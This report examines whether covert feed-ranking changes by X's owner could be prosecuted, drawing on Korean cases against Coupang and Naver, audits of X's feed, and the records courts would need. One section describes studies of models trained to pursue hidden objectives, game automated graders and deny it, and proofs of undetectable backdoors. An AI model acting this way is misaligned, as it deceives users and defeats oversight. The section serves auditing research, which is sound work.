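Prosecutors searched Coupang's headquarters over two days in November 2024 and indicted Coupang and CPLB under the Monopoly Regulation and Fair Trade Act on 1 May 2025. Their main allegation, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Prosecution Indicts Coupang for Manipulating PB Product Search Rankings*, was that Coupang adjusted or fixed the rankings of 51,300 products a total of 160,000 times between March 2019 and November 2024. MLex's *Coupang indicted in South Korea for manipulating search rankings* (2025) summarises the prosecutors' statement, which said they believed the practice had harmed both competing sellers and consumers' ability to choose reasonably priced products.

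The prosecutors charged less than the KFTC had alleged. For some of the algorithms, they found insufficient evidence that Coupang had intentionally adjusted only its own products, contrary to what it had told consumers. They also dropped the accusation about employee reviews because they could not show that Coupang had forced staff to write positive reviews to influence the rankings.

This suggests the prosecutors thought a criminal case needed both a deliberate adjustment in Coupang's favour and a public description that the adjustment contradicted. A secret boost consistent with the description was not enough. Under the same approach in France, X's statements about its feed would matter as much as its code.

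If convicted, Coupang would face a criminal fine of at most 150 million won, less than a thousandth of the penalty the KFTC imposed. Prosecutors charged companies, not individual executives, so nobody faces prison in this case. As of early December 2026, there is no public report of a verdict.

### The Naver ruling

Five months after the indictment, South Korea's highest court made such cases harder to win. Naver, the country's leading search company, ran a price-comparison service and an online marketplace. The KFTC had penalised it for changing the comparison service's algorithm so that products from its own marketplace ranked higher. One of the three violations was deceitful inducement, which the KFTC later also used against Coupang.

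The Supreme Court of Korea's unanimous judgment of 16 October, *2023두32709 시정명령및과징금납부명령취소* (2025), overturned a ruling for the regulator and sent the case back to the Seoul High Court. The judges held that a business may build its own values and commercial strategy into a search algorithm without having to announce them. Designing a ranking to favour the business's own marketplace was therefore not automatically deceit, but it could still be unlawful if it deceived consumers in a way that threatened their ability to choose rationally, or if it damaged fair competition.

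The court then considered what Naver had told shoppers. Naver called the order of products its own ranking and explained that it combined scores for relevance, popularity and trustworthiness. Shoppers could also sort by price, date or number of reviews. The court thought an ordinary consumer would understand from this that the ranking did not simply reflect the qualities of the products. It accepted that the regulator only had to show a risk that consumers would be misled, but found even this hard to establish.

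The judges also criticised how the KFTC had inferred that Naver wanted to restrict competition. Naver had changed its algorithm dozens of times during the period, and the KFTC had selected five changes that produced results in Naver's favour. The court reasoned that search algorithms improve by trial and error and that some bias along the way is unavoidable, so such a selection could distort what the company had intended. X could make the same objection if prosecutors picked out a few helpful changes from years of routine tuning. The objection would be much weaker against a multiplier that applied only to Musk's account.

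Three weeks later Naver won again, this time over its video search. The Supreme Court of Korea's *2023두38219 시정명령및과징금납부명령취소* (2025) quashed the part of the judgment that had gone against the company and dismissed the KFTC's appeal.

Coupang's case differs from Naver's in ways that help the regulator. Placing a product first regardless of its score is harder to defend as an imperfect improvement to an algorithm, and 160,000 adjustments do not look like a handful of selected examples. Coupang's description of its rankings mentioned sales and users' preferences, which shoppers could reasonably take as a sign that other customers liked the top products. But the description also included the words "among other things", and the company can say that its own brands ranked well because they were cheap and popular. In June 2025 it told the appeal court that consumer preferences had guided its results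 (Lee, 2025, *Coupang defends search rankings, rejects KFTC claims of unfair inducement*).

At a hearing a year later, the two sides interpreted the Naver judgment differently. Lee (2026), in *Coupang, KFTC clash over ranking algorithms in latest appeal hearing*, described the main question as whether a shopping ranking should reflect the platform's business judgment or the objective quality of the products. The appeal was still under way in late August 2026, according to Financial News' *Coupang, Already Under Repeated KFTC Scrutiny, Faces Court Battle Over '7-Day Notice'* (2026). The newspaper also reported that courts had entirely overturned an earlier KFTC fine of 3.3 billion won over Coupang's treatment of suppliers.

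The dispute has become political, as has the one at X. A report by the US House Judiciary Committee accuses South Korea of discriminatory enforcement against American-owned companies, and Coupang's parent company is American. In October 2026 the KFTC opened a 40-person bureau for complex cases involving platforms and large business groups. Lee (2026), in *Coupang feared to become 1st target for FTC's investigative task force*, reports that the KFTC's chairman had cited Coupang when explaining why the regulator needed such a bureau.

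### What is missing from a free political feed

Suppose X secretly ranks one political party's posts higher in its feed. A reader in Lille sees more of them and perhaps changes her vote. She may have good reason to be angry, but she has bought nothing and lost no money, and the ordinary law of fraud was not written to cover this kind of harm.

American wire fraud requires a scheme to obtain "money or property" through false pretences. In *Ciminelli v. United States* (2023), the Supreme Court held that depriving people of information they need for economic decisions is not wire fraud, because that information is not traditional property. The reader in Lille lost only information about how X had chosen her posts. French fraud (*escroquerie*) requires the offender to use fraudulent manoeuvres, or certain other kinds of deceit, to make somebody hand over money or property, provide a service or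 accept an obligation, at their own or someone else's expense. A prosecutor could argue that users provide data and attention in return for the feed, but users would probably have provided both without the boost.

Consumer law is more promising because it does not always require a purchase. In a 2018 civil case about unfair contract terms, a Paris court rejected Twitter's argument that French consumer law did not apply to its free service. The court reasoned that users gave Twitter personal data in exchange for the service, and that Twitter exploited this data commercially. The European Commission's guidance on misleading practices also treats continuing to scroll through a feed as a decision that consumer law can protect.

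On this reasoning, X might commit a misleading commercial practice if it told users that it treated all accounts alike while boosting one of them. Leaving out important information could be enough, as in Apple's case. X would answer that consumer law protects economic choices and that a complaint about political balance is not economic. A criminal court, which must interpret offences strictly, might well agree. None of the nine counts in the Paris case is for fraud, deception or a misleading commercial practice.

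Paying subscribers have a stronger complaint because X has told them what their money buys, such as priority for their replies. If X took the money and secretly switched off that priority for subscribers who criticised Musk, prosecutors would have a payment, a specific promise and an identifiable loss, even if each subscriber lost only a few euros. This case is hypothetical, but regulators already punish simpler versions of it. In June 2026 the KFTC fined Coupang 500 million won, the legal maximum, over misleading advertisements about discounts for paying members, as The Korea Times' *Fair trade watchdog slaps $327,000 fine on Coupang for misleading ads* (2026) reports. Subscribers whose own posts get the promised priority have a weaker complaint if X boosts somebody else.

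Advertisers spend much more than subscribers, but a political tilt may not affect what they buy. A company that pays for a million views by women in France gets them whether or not Musk's posts appear nearby. Under the reasoning of *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), that company could still be a fraud victim if X won its business with a false statement, for instance that X never boosted political accounts. The contractor in that case had won work painting structures in Philadelphia by falsely promising to buy supplies from a disadvantaged business. The Supreme Court upheld his wire-fraud conviction without requiring prosecutors to prove that he meant to cause a financial loss. In a case over X's advertising, prosecutors would have to show that the lie was important to the purchase and that the people who told it knew it was false.

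Investors also rely on what a company says when they buy its shares. Shareholders sued Coupang in New York in August 2022, alleging that the registration statement for its stock-market listing contained misleading statements and omissions. They claimed, among other things, that Coupang had adjusted its search algorithms to favour its own products. In 2023 they added allegations of securities fraud, according to the quarterly report that Coupang (2026) filed in May. The lawsuit is civil, but deliberate securities fraud is also a crime in the United States.

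Investors can sue more easily over a false statement than over an owner's silence. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors cannot sue over a pure omission under the main rule against misleading statements in securities sales. They can sue over a half-truth, such as a description of a ranking system that leaves out a special rule for the owner. Stricter duties apply to documents for a public share offering, where a company can be liable for omitting facts that the law required it to include. In all these cases, the omission must matter to the value of the shares. A boost for Musk's posts might matter if it drove away advertisers, but investors would have little basis for a claim if it had no effect on the business.

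### The referral to US authorities

The Paris prosecutor has suggested that X's investors may have been among those deceived, though the suspicion concerns Grok's images and not the feed. In March 2026 the prosecutor's office alerted the US Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets. *French prosecutors summon Elon Musk over X’s alleged “complicity* (Petrequin, 2026) reports that the office wrote that the controversy over Grok's sexual deepfakes might have been "deliberately orchestrated to artificially boost the value" of X and xAI. The office linked this to the stock-market listing planned for June 2026, after xAI's merger with SpaceX, and said X had clearly been losing momentum.

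The prosecutor's theory is presumably that the scandal brought Grok attention and users, which made the companies look more valuable. The prosecutor's office has published no evidence for this. Grok's owner could have allowed the images through carelessness, or to attract users with a permissive chatbot, without planning a scandal. A scandal can also lower a company's value by bringing investigations and frightening advertisers.

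Even if somebody planned the controversy, it might not be market manipulation. The US Supreme Court has used that term for practices such as sham trades, which mislead investors by creating false market activity. The images and the public reaction in this case were real. Prosecutors would have a clearer case if the companies had given investors false figures or a false explanation for the growth in use.

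There is also no public report that either agency has acted on the alert. The Wall Street Journal reported in April that the Justice Department had refused French requests for help with the investigation. According to Petrequin's account of the story, the department wrote in a letter that France was trying to regulate a social media platform through a "politically charged criminal proceeding". The refusal does not show what the department thought of the suspicion about company values.

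### France's law on foreign interference

A French law of 25 July 2024 added Article 411-12 to the Penal Code, which raises the maximum sentence for many offences when the offender acts to serve the interests of a foreign power, or of a company or organisation that is foreign or under foreign control. This is an aggravating circumstance, so prosecutors must first prove another offence, and a political motive does not make a covert boost a crime if it is neither tampering nor fraud. The article also cannot apply to acts before the law took effect, including the boost that Musk's posts reportedly received in February 2023.

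On 21 January 2026 the justice minister told prosecutors to make fuller use of these powers. The Ministère de la Justice's *Circulaire relative à la mobilisation de l’autorité judiciaire* (2026) confirms that the aggravating circumstance covers the computer-tampering offences, along with fraud and most offences against people. It suggests using the tampering offences against networks of automated accounts that spread false news in a coordinated and inauthentic way. That example involves outsiders who manipulate a platform, and the circular does not discuss an owner who changes its own recommender system.

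Read literally, Article 411-12 could cover such an owner. X Corp is a foreign company, and an engineer who boosts posts to increase its profits acts to serve its interests. But this reading would treat ordinary commercial motives as foreign interference whenever the employer was not French. The circular describes interference as one state's intervention in another's domestic politics, usually in secret and with hostile intent, and contrasts it with influence, which can be open and beneficial. A circular does not bind judges, but it shows how the ministry understands interference.

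Musk's personal political preferences fit the text less well than X's commercial interests do. If he boosts a French candidate because he agrees with them, he serves himself and the candidate, and neither is a foreign power or company. The prosecutor would need evidence that he acted for a government or meant to benefit one of his companies. His work for the Trump administration in early 2025 would be relevant to whether he acted for a government but would not prove it, since he could have held a government post and still run X for his own reasons. The May 2026 counts against X, which came after the circular, do not include the circumstance.

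The circular also refers prosecutors to Article L. 97 of the Electoral Code, which provides for up to a year in prison for anyone who uses false news, slanderous rumours or "other fraudulent manoeuvres" to divert votes or persuade people not to vote. The offence does not require a buyer, a financial loss or a foreign offender. A secret boost before an election could arguably be a fraudulent manoeuvre, especially if the platform had promised neutrality. The prosecutor would still have to prove that the boost changed how somebody voted, which is very difficult because voters also see thousands of other posts, read newspapers and talk to their families.

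In France, a faster civil procedure applies during the three months before the month of a national election. A judge in Paris must rule within 48 hours on a request to stop the deliberate mass distribution of false information by artificial or automated means. The Constitutional Council has limited the procedure to manifestly false information that clearly threatens the fairness of the vote. A feed could favour one party without showing any false posts, by giving its supporters' sincere opinions more prominence than everyone else's.

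## What can tests from outside show about a hidden change?

Tests from outside can show that a feed or an AI model favours some material, and sometimes roughly when this began, but not who caused it or why. Several studies found that X's feed gave right-leaning posts more prominence in 2023 and 2024 than a chronological feed did, but none proves that anyone at X did this on purpose.

An audit is a structured test of what a system does. Researchers who have no access to the company's computers use four main methods.

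| Method | What researchers do | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donated user data | Record the feeds of volunteers | What real people saw | Volunteers may not be typical users |
| Automated test accounts | Run artificial accounts with chosen settings | How the feed treats accounts that differ in known ways | The accounts are new and unlike real users |
| Before-and-after analysis | Compare public view and like counts around a date | Whether an account's reach jumped, and when | Other events may have happened at the same time |
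| Randomised experiment | Assign real users to different feeds by lot | How a feed affects the people who use it | It usually compares whole feeds, not one hidden rule |

### Feeds that volunteers share

In early 2023 a French team that included David Chavalarias and Maziyar Panahi, whom X later accused of bias, recorded volunteers' Twitter feeds through a browser extension. For each of the 463 volunteers in its main analysis, the team compared the posts in the feed with all the posts from the accounts that volunteer followed. If, for example, insults make up 2 per cent of what those accounts post but 3 per cent of what the volunteer sees, the feed has amplified insults by 50 per cent. The team found that feeds amplified toxic posts (insults, threats and obscenities) by 49 per cent.

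The political results varied with the volunteers' own leanings. Volunteers on the left and centre-left saw 21 per cent more from like-minded accounts than a neutral selection would have shown them, and 31 per cent less from right-leaning ones. Centre-right volunteers saw less from like-minded accounts and 88 per cent more from accounts further to the right. But the centre-right group had only 33 people, and the margin of error on the 88 per cent figure means the increase could be anywhere from 31 to 168 per cent.

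The team also noticed that toxic posts drew more than twice as many likes and replies per view as other posts. A system that ranks posts by predicted likes and replies will therefore tend to promote toxic posts even if nobody programmed it to.

Most of the volunteers had heard of the project through the press or advertisements, and all of them used Twitter on a desktop computer. An analysis that pools weeks of posts by thousands of authors is also poorly suited to detecting a boost for a single author.

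### Automated test accounts

Researchers can control what a platform knows about a user by setting up test accounts, which they call sock puppets. In *Auditing Political Exposure Bias*, Ye, Luceri and Ferrara (2024) ran 120 of them on X from 2 October to 19 November 2024, around the US presidential election. Thirty accounts followed left-leaning media and politicians, 30 followed right-leaning ones, 30 followed a balanced mixture and 30 followed nobody. Software read each feed four times a day without liking or clicking anything, and collected 9.79 million posts.

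The accounts that followed nobody are the most informative, because X had little information about their tastes. Among the 20 authors that X recommended to them most, right-leaning authors received 30 per cent of the exposure and left-leaning authors 13 per cent. The exposure measure gives more weight to posts near the top of the feed. Among the top 100 authors, the figures were 31 and 21 per cent. However, the balanced accounts received a roughly even mixture of left and right, which fits poorly with a simple rule that promotes right-leaning authors to everybody.

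The same study measured how much more or less each author appeared in partisan accounts' feeds than in the balanced accounts' feeds. Musk was among the authors whose exposure fell most for left-leaning accounts. This does not rule out a secret boost, because a boost that applied to all readers would largely cancel out of the comparison. For example, if Musk's exposure were 4 in the left-leaning feeds and 9 in the balanced ones, the study's formula, which adds one to each figure, would give a ratio of 5 to 10, a reduction of 50 per cent. If X doubled his exposure everywhere, the ratio would be 9 to 19, a reduction of 53 per cent, which is almost the same.

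A second team, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), gave its test accounts more lifelike behaviour in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*. They created 14 fictional Americans with different ages, backgrounds and political views, and ran 80 accounts for each. An AI model read every post and chose, in character, whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. The 1,120 accounts were active from 5 to 28 November 2024, and each used both the algorithmic "For You" feed and the chronological "Following" feed.

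Right-leaning posts were 23 per cent more common in the algorithmic feed, making up about 18 posts in every 100 instead of 15. The share of left-leaning posts did not change significantly overall. The increase in right-leaning posts was almost the same for left-leaning characters (22 per cent) as for right-leaning ones (25 per cent), so X was not simply giving people more of what they agreed with.

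Another possible explanation is that the Republicans had just won the election, and posts celebrating the victory may have attracted unusually strong reactions. Morosini and colleagues caution that such patterns are often "emergent consequences of optimization objectives", meaning that they arise because the system is optimized for a general target such as engagement. The feeds also drew on different sets of posts, since "For You" includes posts from accounts the user doesn't follow and "Following" does not.

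Both teams used new accounts, which X may treat differently from established ones. A company could also detect test accounts and show them a cleaner feed, much as Volkswagen's software detected emissions tests. There is no evidence that X has done this, but Morosini and colleagues had to imitate human browsing speeds to reduce the risk that X would suspend their accounts.

### An experiment on real users

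A randomised experiment gives the strongest evidence of cause and effect, because chance alone decides who gets which feed. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (*Nature*, 2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid American users of X to stay on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. The 4,965 people who finished answered questions about politics before and after.

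The political effect appeared among the 1,206 people who had been using the chronological feed before the experiment. Those whom the researchers switched to the algorithmic feed moved to the right on several questions, compared with those who stayed:

- They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to give priority to issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime.
- They were 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable.
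- They were 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky.

Their party loyalties did not change. Switching people from the algorithmic to the chronological feed had no comparable effect. The researchers' explanation is that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts they kept seeing after it was turned off. But the two groups had originally chosen different feeds, so differences in personality may also have contributed.

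Some participants let a browser extension save the first 100 posts from each feed. Conservative posts were about 20 per cent more likely to appear in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, liberal posts 3 per cent more likely, and posts from news organisations 58 per cent less likely. The posts in the algorithmic feed also had several times as many likes.

The experiment supports a causal claim about the algorithmic feed as a whole. It does not isolate the effect of any one rule or show that X had recently added one. To test a particular hidden change in this way, researchers would have to assign some users to the feed with the change and others to the feed without it, and only X could do that. Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that X could also have altered its algorithm during the seven weeks without their knowledge.

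Part of the skew is older than Musk's ownership, so a conservative tilt in 2023 is weak evidence that his staff introduced one. Graham, one of the researchers who studied Musk's posts in 2024, points to a 2022 study which found that Twitter's algorithm amplified the mainstream right more than the left in six of seven countries. Twitter's own researchers carried out that study with data that outsiders could not get, and even their results depended on what they counted. *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (2026) notes that the study found no significant link between an individual politician's party and how much the algorithm amplified that politician.

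In a separate experiment in 2025, researchers re-ranked users' X feeds to reduce posts expressing partisan hostility and antidemocratic attitudes. Users' feelings towards their political opponents shifted by more than two points on a scale from 0 to 100. This is evidence that a hidden ranking change could influence people, but not that X made one.

### A sudden jump in one account's views

A before-and-after analysis comes closest to detecting a boost for one person, because it looks at that person's figures around a date. Suppose that an owner's typical post gets 10 million views before a certain day and 24 million afterwards. Over the same period, typical views for matched accounts, which have similar audiences and subjects, rise from 10 million to 12 million. Whatever lifted the matched accounts by a fifth probably lifted the owner too, so researchers would have expected the owner to reach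 about 12 million. The actual figure is twice as high:

(24 ÷ 10) ÷ (12 ÷ 10) = 2.4 ÷ 1.2 = 2

A twofold rise is left unexplained. A secret multiplier could have caused it, but so could several innocent events:

- A news story may have drawn attention to the owner and not to the matched accounts.
- The owner's critics may have left the platform while admirers joined.
- The owner may have begun to write more provocative posts, which an engagement target would favour without any new rule.
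- The owner may have posted less often or at better times, so that each post reached more people.

Researchers can test some of these explanations. If views of posts about the owner's holidays rose as much as views of posts about the news, the news is a less likely cause. Researchers can also repeat the calculation for other accounts and other dates. If one comparable account in ten shows a twofold rise in an ordinary month, the same rise in the owner's views is weak evidence of a hidden change. Even if a multiplier caused the rise, doubled views would not show that the multiplier was two.

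Graham and Andrejevic (2024) applied this method to Musk's account. They used publicly available figures for posts between 1 January and 25 October 2024 and compared Musk's account with those of other prominent political figures, including Kamala Harris, Bernie Sanders and Tucker Carlson. Using a statistical test that adds up deviations from the average, they dated the break in Musk's figures to around 13 July 2024. Musk endorsed Trump that day, shortly after a gunman shot at Trump. The table shows the rises after the break, and its last column applies the calculation above to the researchers' figures.

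| Measure | Musk | Comparison accounts | Unexplained factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Views | +138% | +57% | 1.5 |
| Reposts | +238% | +152% | 1.3 |
| Likes | +186% | +130% | 1.2 |

The gap is largest for views. This would fit with X having started to show Musk's posts to less interested people, but a burst of news coverage would also bring curious readers who view a post without liking it.

Iyer (2024), in *New Research Points to Possible Algorithmic Bias on X*, reports another version of the result, in which Musk's posts gained about 6.4 million more views than other accounts' posts did. This figure probably overstates the unexplained gain, because Musk's posts already averaged 4.43 million more views than the others, and the same percentage growth adds more views to a larger account. A rise of 50 per cent adds 5 million views to a post with 10 million but only 1 million to a post with 2 million.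 The percentages in the table avoid this problem.

The date is a more serious difficulty. An attempt to assassinate a presidential candidate was among the biggest news events of the year, and Musk's endorsement was itself news, so his views could have risen without a boost. The news may also have hidden part of a boost, because Harris, whose account was in the comparison group, became the Democratic candidate soon afterwards, which presumably raised her views and so the group's average.

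Another problem is that the researchers found the date by looking for a jump in Musk's figures and then used the same figures to measure the jump. Choosing a date this way makes a large result more likely, even by chance. Researchers avoid this problem when a company announces its change. *Hiding Liker Identity Did Not Increase Engagement With Reputationally Risky Content* (2026) examined X's decision to hide the names of people who like a post. Because the change was known, the study could test a specific prediction, that people would engage more with embarrassing or controversial posts once nobody could see who had liked them. It found no such increase. Somebody looking for a covert change has to work out both when it happened and what changed from its effects.

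Graham and Andrejevic found much weaker evidence of bias in a second analysis, which covered 56,184 posts by popular Republican and Democratic accounts. Republican accounts gained more views after mid-July, but reposts did not differ significantly between the parties. X had restricted researchers' access to data, so the collection may have missed some posts. Graham and Andrejevic concluded that without access to X's inner workings, nobody could know for sure whether it was boosting its owner.

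### Putting questions to an AI model

A chatbot is easier to test than a feed in one respect, because anyone can ask it the same question hundreds of times. Its answers vary, so one strange reply proves little, but a pattern over many replies can be convincing. A researcher could ask it 100 times to assess its owner and 100 times, in the same words, to assess a rival executive. If 20 of the answers about the owner and 60 of those about the rival were critical, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance. The rival may have done more to deserve criticism, but repeating the test every week would show whether the difference appeared suddenly.

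Questioning a model can also suggest how it was changed. Companies often let software developers use a model without the system prompt from the company's own app. If a bias appears in the app but not in the developers' version, the likely source is the system prompt or an output filter. If it appears in both, training is more likely, though the developers' version may have hidden instructions of its own.

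Finding a bias is much harder when nobody knows what to look for. In a 2025 study, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and not to reveal it. The objective was to give answers that the model had learned automated graders would score highly, even when users would not want them. Four teams then tried to discover the objective, and three succeeded (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026). Those three could examine the model's internal numbers and training data. The fourth could only put questions to the model, as is the case for most outside researchers.

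Sheshadri and colleagues repeated the exercise on a larger scale. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and trained them to deny it. One behaviour was a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. An AI investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses, and the researchers counted a success if any of the ten was right. The investigator succeeded in 35.5 per cent of attempts with ordinary conversation alone, and in 58 per cent with the best additional tool. On the models that were hardest to audit, the average success rate across all tools was 22 per cent.

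Behaviour that appears in most conversations, such as flattery, was easy to find, but behaviour that depends on who is asking was harder. One model gave only positive feedback to people who said they were Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally. The investigator rarely noticed this until it had a tool that made the model write the user's side of a conversation. The model then wrote messages from users who claimed to work for Anthropic, which showed the investigator what to test next. The same problem could arise if a company made its system treat journalists or French voters differently.

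Tools that examine a model's internal numbers did worse in this benchmark than the best questioning tools. One of them, which pushes a model towards honesty, often made models admit to faults they did not have. A chatbot's statement that its owner has tampered with it is therefore poor evidence. The investigator was a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and a stronger one would probably find more. But the researchers implanted the behaviours by narrow training on specific examples, and biases that develop more gradually may be harder to detect.

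### Backdoors that no test can find

Testers cannot find some hidden behaviour by questioning a system, however many questions they ask. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved this in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* for classifiers, which are programs that sort inputs into categories. In their example, a bank hires an outside company to build a program for approving loans. The company adds a backdoor, a secret way to change the program's decision. It can then tell a favoured customer to alter a few digits of the requested amount so that the program approves the loan.

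The first construction uses digital signatures. A digital signature is a string of numbers that only the holder of a secret key can produce but a program can check. The altered classifier checks every input for a valid signature and gives the same answer as the original unless it finds one, in which case it gives the answer the key holder wants. To trigger the backdoor, a tester would have to forge a signature, which cryptographers consider practically impossible. Even a tester who could try inputs on both the original and the altered classifier would not find one on which they differ.

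That guarantee covers only people who put questions to the program. Someone who read its code might notice the signature check. For two simpler kinds of classifier, the researchers proved that the dishonest company can hide its change even from people who have the complete program and its training data. The company follows the normal training procedure but secretly chooses the random numbers that the procedure starts from. Nobody can then tell the altered classifier from an honest one in a reasonable time. Both proofs assume that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any computer to solve quickly.

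The theorem means that a clean test result cannot prove that a model has no backdoor. It is less of an obstacle to detecting mass manipulation. A backdoor stays hidden because it does nothing until somebody supplies the trigger, but a bias meant to sway millions of people has to appear in answers to ordinary questions, where testers can find it. The proofs also do not cover chatbots.

A chatbot's owner controls the software between the user and the model, so it could add a trigger that activates the hidden change to messages from chosen users, such as voters in one region. It could also give those users a different system prompt, which requires no cryptography. In either case, outside testers would see nothing unusual unless one of their accounts belonged to the chosen group.

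### Skewed output, deliberate change and criminal intent

Showing that a system's output is skewed does not show that somebody deliberately changed the system, and neither finding establishes criminal intent. Outside tests support a finding of skewed output on X. Studies using different methods agree that its algorithmic feed favoured right-leaning content for American users in 2023 and late 2024. These studies do not cover the French feed in January 2025, when prosecutors received the two reports that started their investigation. X has since rewritten its recommender system, so the results may not describe the feed of late 2026 either.

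For a deliberate change, outside tests offer at most circumstantial evidence. The jump in Musk's views is the best candidate, and it has a plausible innocent explanation. Published code might seem to fill the gap, but Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, found 13 places where the version that X released in September 2025 depended on something X had left out. The missing pieces included the models that rank posts and the working values of 30 ranking weights. (X published working settings for its rewritten system in August 2026.)

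Bekavac and Mayer found that X's software contained a label for a post's political inclination, assigned by Grok. In the released code, the label did not affect ranking, although X counted how often each user saw posts with it. Parts of the system that X had not released could also read the label. The finding therefore shows that X was able to sort posts by politics, but not that it used this ability to promote any of them.

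Outside tests can help investigators decide where to look, but they cannot establish criminal intent, because a bug, an engagement target and a secret order can all produce the same feed. The Volkswagen case began with such tests in 2014, when researchers at West Virginia University measured excess emissions from two of the company's diesel models on the road. The measurements did not show why emissions were high, but American regulators kept asking Volkswagen for the reason until it admitted the cheating in September 2015.

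## What internal records would a court need, and can investigators get them?

To convict an owner over a covert change, a court would need evidence of who altered the system, who ordered it and what they knew. Most of that evidence exists only in the company's records. French investigators have wide powers to demand and seize such records, but X probably keeps most of them in the United States. X refused to hand over its algorithm in July 2025, and the US Justice Department has reportedly declined to help. There is no public sign that investigators have obtained the records of how X's feed works.

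### From a settings file to a decision

Suppose a manager asks for a boost and an engineer multiplies one account's scores by 1,000. French criminal courts accept almost any kind of evidence and weigh it freely, so no single record is essential, but the prosecutor would still have to answer most of the questions in this table.

| Question | Useful records | What they may leave open |
|---|---|---|
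| What changed? | Code history, settings files, saved models, system-prompt history | Whether the change reached any users |
| When? | Deployment logs, which show when each version went live | Companies often delete old logs |
| By whose hand? | Login records, reviewers' approvals | Somebody else may have used the account |
| On whose order? | Internal messages, task records, testimony | A spoken order may leave no trace |
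| With what effect? | Experiment logs, records of what users saw | The company may not have run an experiment |
| For what purpose? | Messages, testimony | People can have several motives |
| How did they hide it? | Restricted files, misleading descriptions, public statements | Silence may be routine |

Programmers keep code in a version-control system, which saves the old and new text of every change with an author's name and a time. In Git, the most widely used system, each saved change also has a cryptographic fingerprint, a string of characters calculated from its contents and from the fingerprint of the change before it. Anyone who rewrites an old change therefore alters every later fingerprint, and an earlier copy on a colleague's laptop would expose the difference. The author's name is weaker evidence because the engineer's own computer supplies it, so investigators would check it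 against the server's login records.

The code history may not record the relevant change, because engineers often control software with configuration flags, which are settings outside the main code, like Twitter's ranking weights. For example, a multiplier could be in the code for a year with a value of 1 until somebody set it to 1,000. Investigators would then need the settings log, with the old value, the new value and the account that made the change.

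Fingerprints can also identify AI models. If a saved copy has the same fingerprint as the model listed in the deployment log for 14 May, it is almost certainly the model that answered users that day. Experts could then compare its answers with those of the previous version. This depends on the company having saved the right copies, and X trains its ranking model continuously, according to helloai's *X just open-sourced its algorithm again. This time it's one model*. A system prompt is much easier to examine because it is readable text. xAI presumably consulted a similar log when it gave the time of the May 2025 edit to Grok's prompt as about 3:15 a.m.

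Large platforms often run a randomised experiment to measure the effect of a change. Suppose 100,000 people get a feed with the multiplier and see the owner's posts three times a day on average, while another 100,000 get a feed without it and see them twice. The multiplier has added an average of one view per person per day. If a company in a hurry skipped this test, experts could rank the same posts with and without the multiplier, but they would need user data as well as code: the model, the candidate posts and each user's history, all as they stood at the time.

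A prosecutor does not have to prove a political motive, because French law normally separates intent from motive, but motive still helps to rule out a bug. In the FTX trial, prosecutors could compare a code change with a public statement from the same day and call the engineer who had made the change. A misleading file description, such as "fix ranking error" on a boost for the owner, would be similar evidence, since engineers normally describe changes so that colleagues can understand them.

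### The student with the rising marks

A French case about altered exam marks shows what a court can establish from incomplete computer records. Florian Y. had studied at the Melun branch of the university Paris 2. Investigators compared several thousand marks from 2003 to 2008 in the university's computer system with the handwritten marks from the examiners' meetings. Only the marks of Florian Y., his sister and a close friend differed.

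Many of the marks were wrong, and every error raised a mark. The trial judges held that this pattern, together with the ties between the three students, ruled out mistyping. They did not calculate the odds, but if typing errors are equally likely to raise or lower a mark, the chance that ten errors all raise it is (1/2)^10, or about one in 1,000. The chance that they would also all benefit three people who know one another is even smaller.

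The evidence that Florian Y. had made the changes was circumstantial. Only five computers at the branch gave access to the marks program, and staff had often seen him near one of them, in the language laboratory. He was good with computers, had helped the laboratory's manager with hers and was sometimes alone in the room. He had also used the false transcripts in applications. He objected that nobody had shown which computer he used or proved that he had forced his way into the program. The Cour de cassation (2016) upheld his conviction for unauthorised access and forgery, with a six-month suspended sentence, a €3,000 fine and a five-year ban from public employment. It left the weighing of the evidence to the lower courts.

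Missing logs would therefore not necessarily defeat a case against X. But proof that Florian Y. had altered the marks nearly settled his guilt, because he had no right to touch them. Engineers at X change weights as part of their job, so proof that one had done so would not by itself show wrongdoing.

### What could take the place of the handwritten marks?

The examiners' marks were a good reference record because the people entitled to decide them had written them down before anyone altered the computer copy. Several other kinds of record could serve this purpose for a feed, but all of them are worse.

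The previous version of the code shows exactly what changed, but a change alone doesn't prove manipulation, because legitimate improvements also change the code. Researchers can easily compare X's "For You" feed with the chronological feed, but X never promised that the two would be similar. Internal design documents and reviewers' approvals are closer to the examiners' marks, since they record what people with authority decided. They would be strong evidence against an employee who evaded review, but weaker evidence against an owner, who can overrule the reviewers.

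That leaves the company's public description of its system. Outsiders can keep dated copies, so the company cannot quietly rewrite it. But most descriptions, such as a promise to show people what interests them, are too vague to compare with a feed post by post.

X may have created a much better reference when it published its working settings in August 2026. If the live settings contain a multiplier for Musk's account and the published file does not, investigators could find the difference by comparing them. The file would help little with the changes that Bothorel complained about in January 2025, 19 months before it was published.

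Investigators would also have to look at all the changes from the period, because a handful of examples would not be enough. In the exam case they checked thousands of marks, whereas South Korea's regulator ran into trouble against Naver because it selected five changes that helped its case out of dozens. If every unexplained exception in X's settings favoured Musk or accounts close to him, the pattern would begin to resemble the one in the student's case.

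### What X's published code leaves out

None of X's main code releases would let a court reconstruct a past feed. The code has been partly public since 2023, and in January 2026 Musk promised to release "all code used to determine what organic and advertising posts are recommended". He said X would repeat this every four weeks with notes on what had changed, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026).

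| Release | What X published | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Much of the ranking code | Training data and the ranking models' internal numbers |
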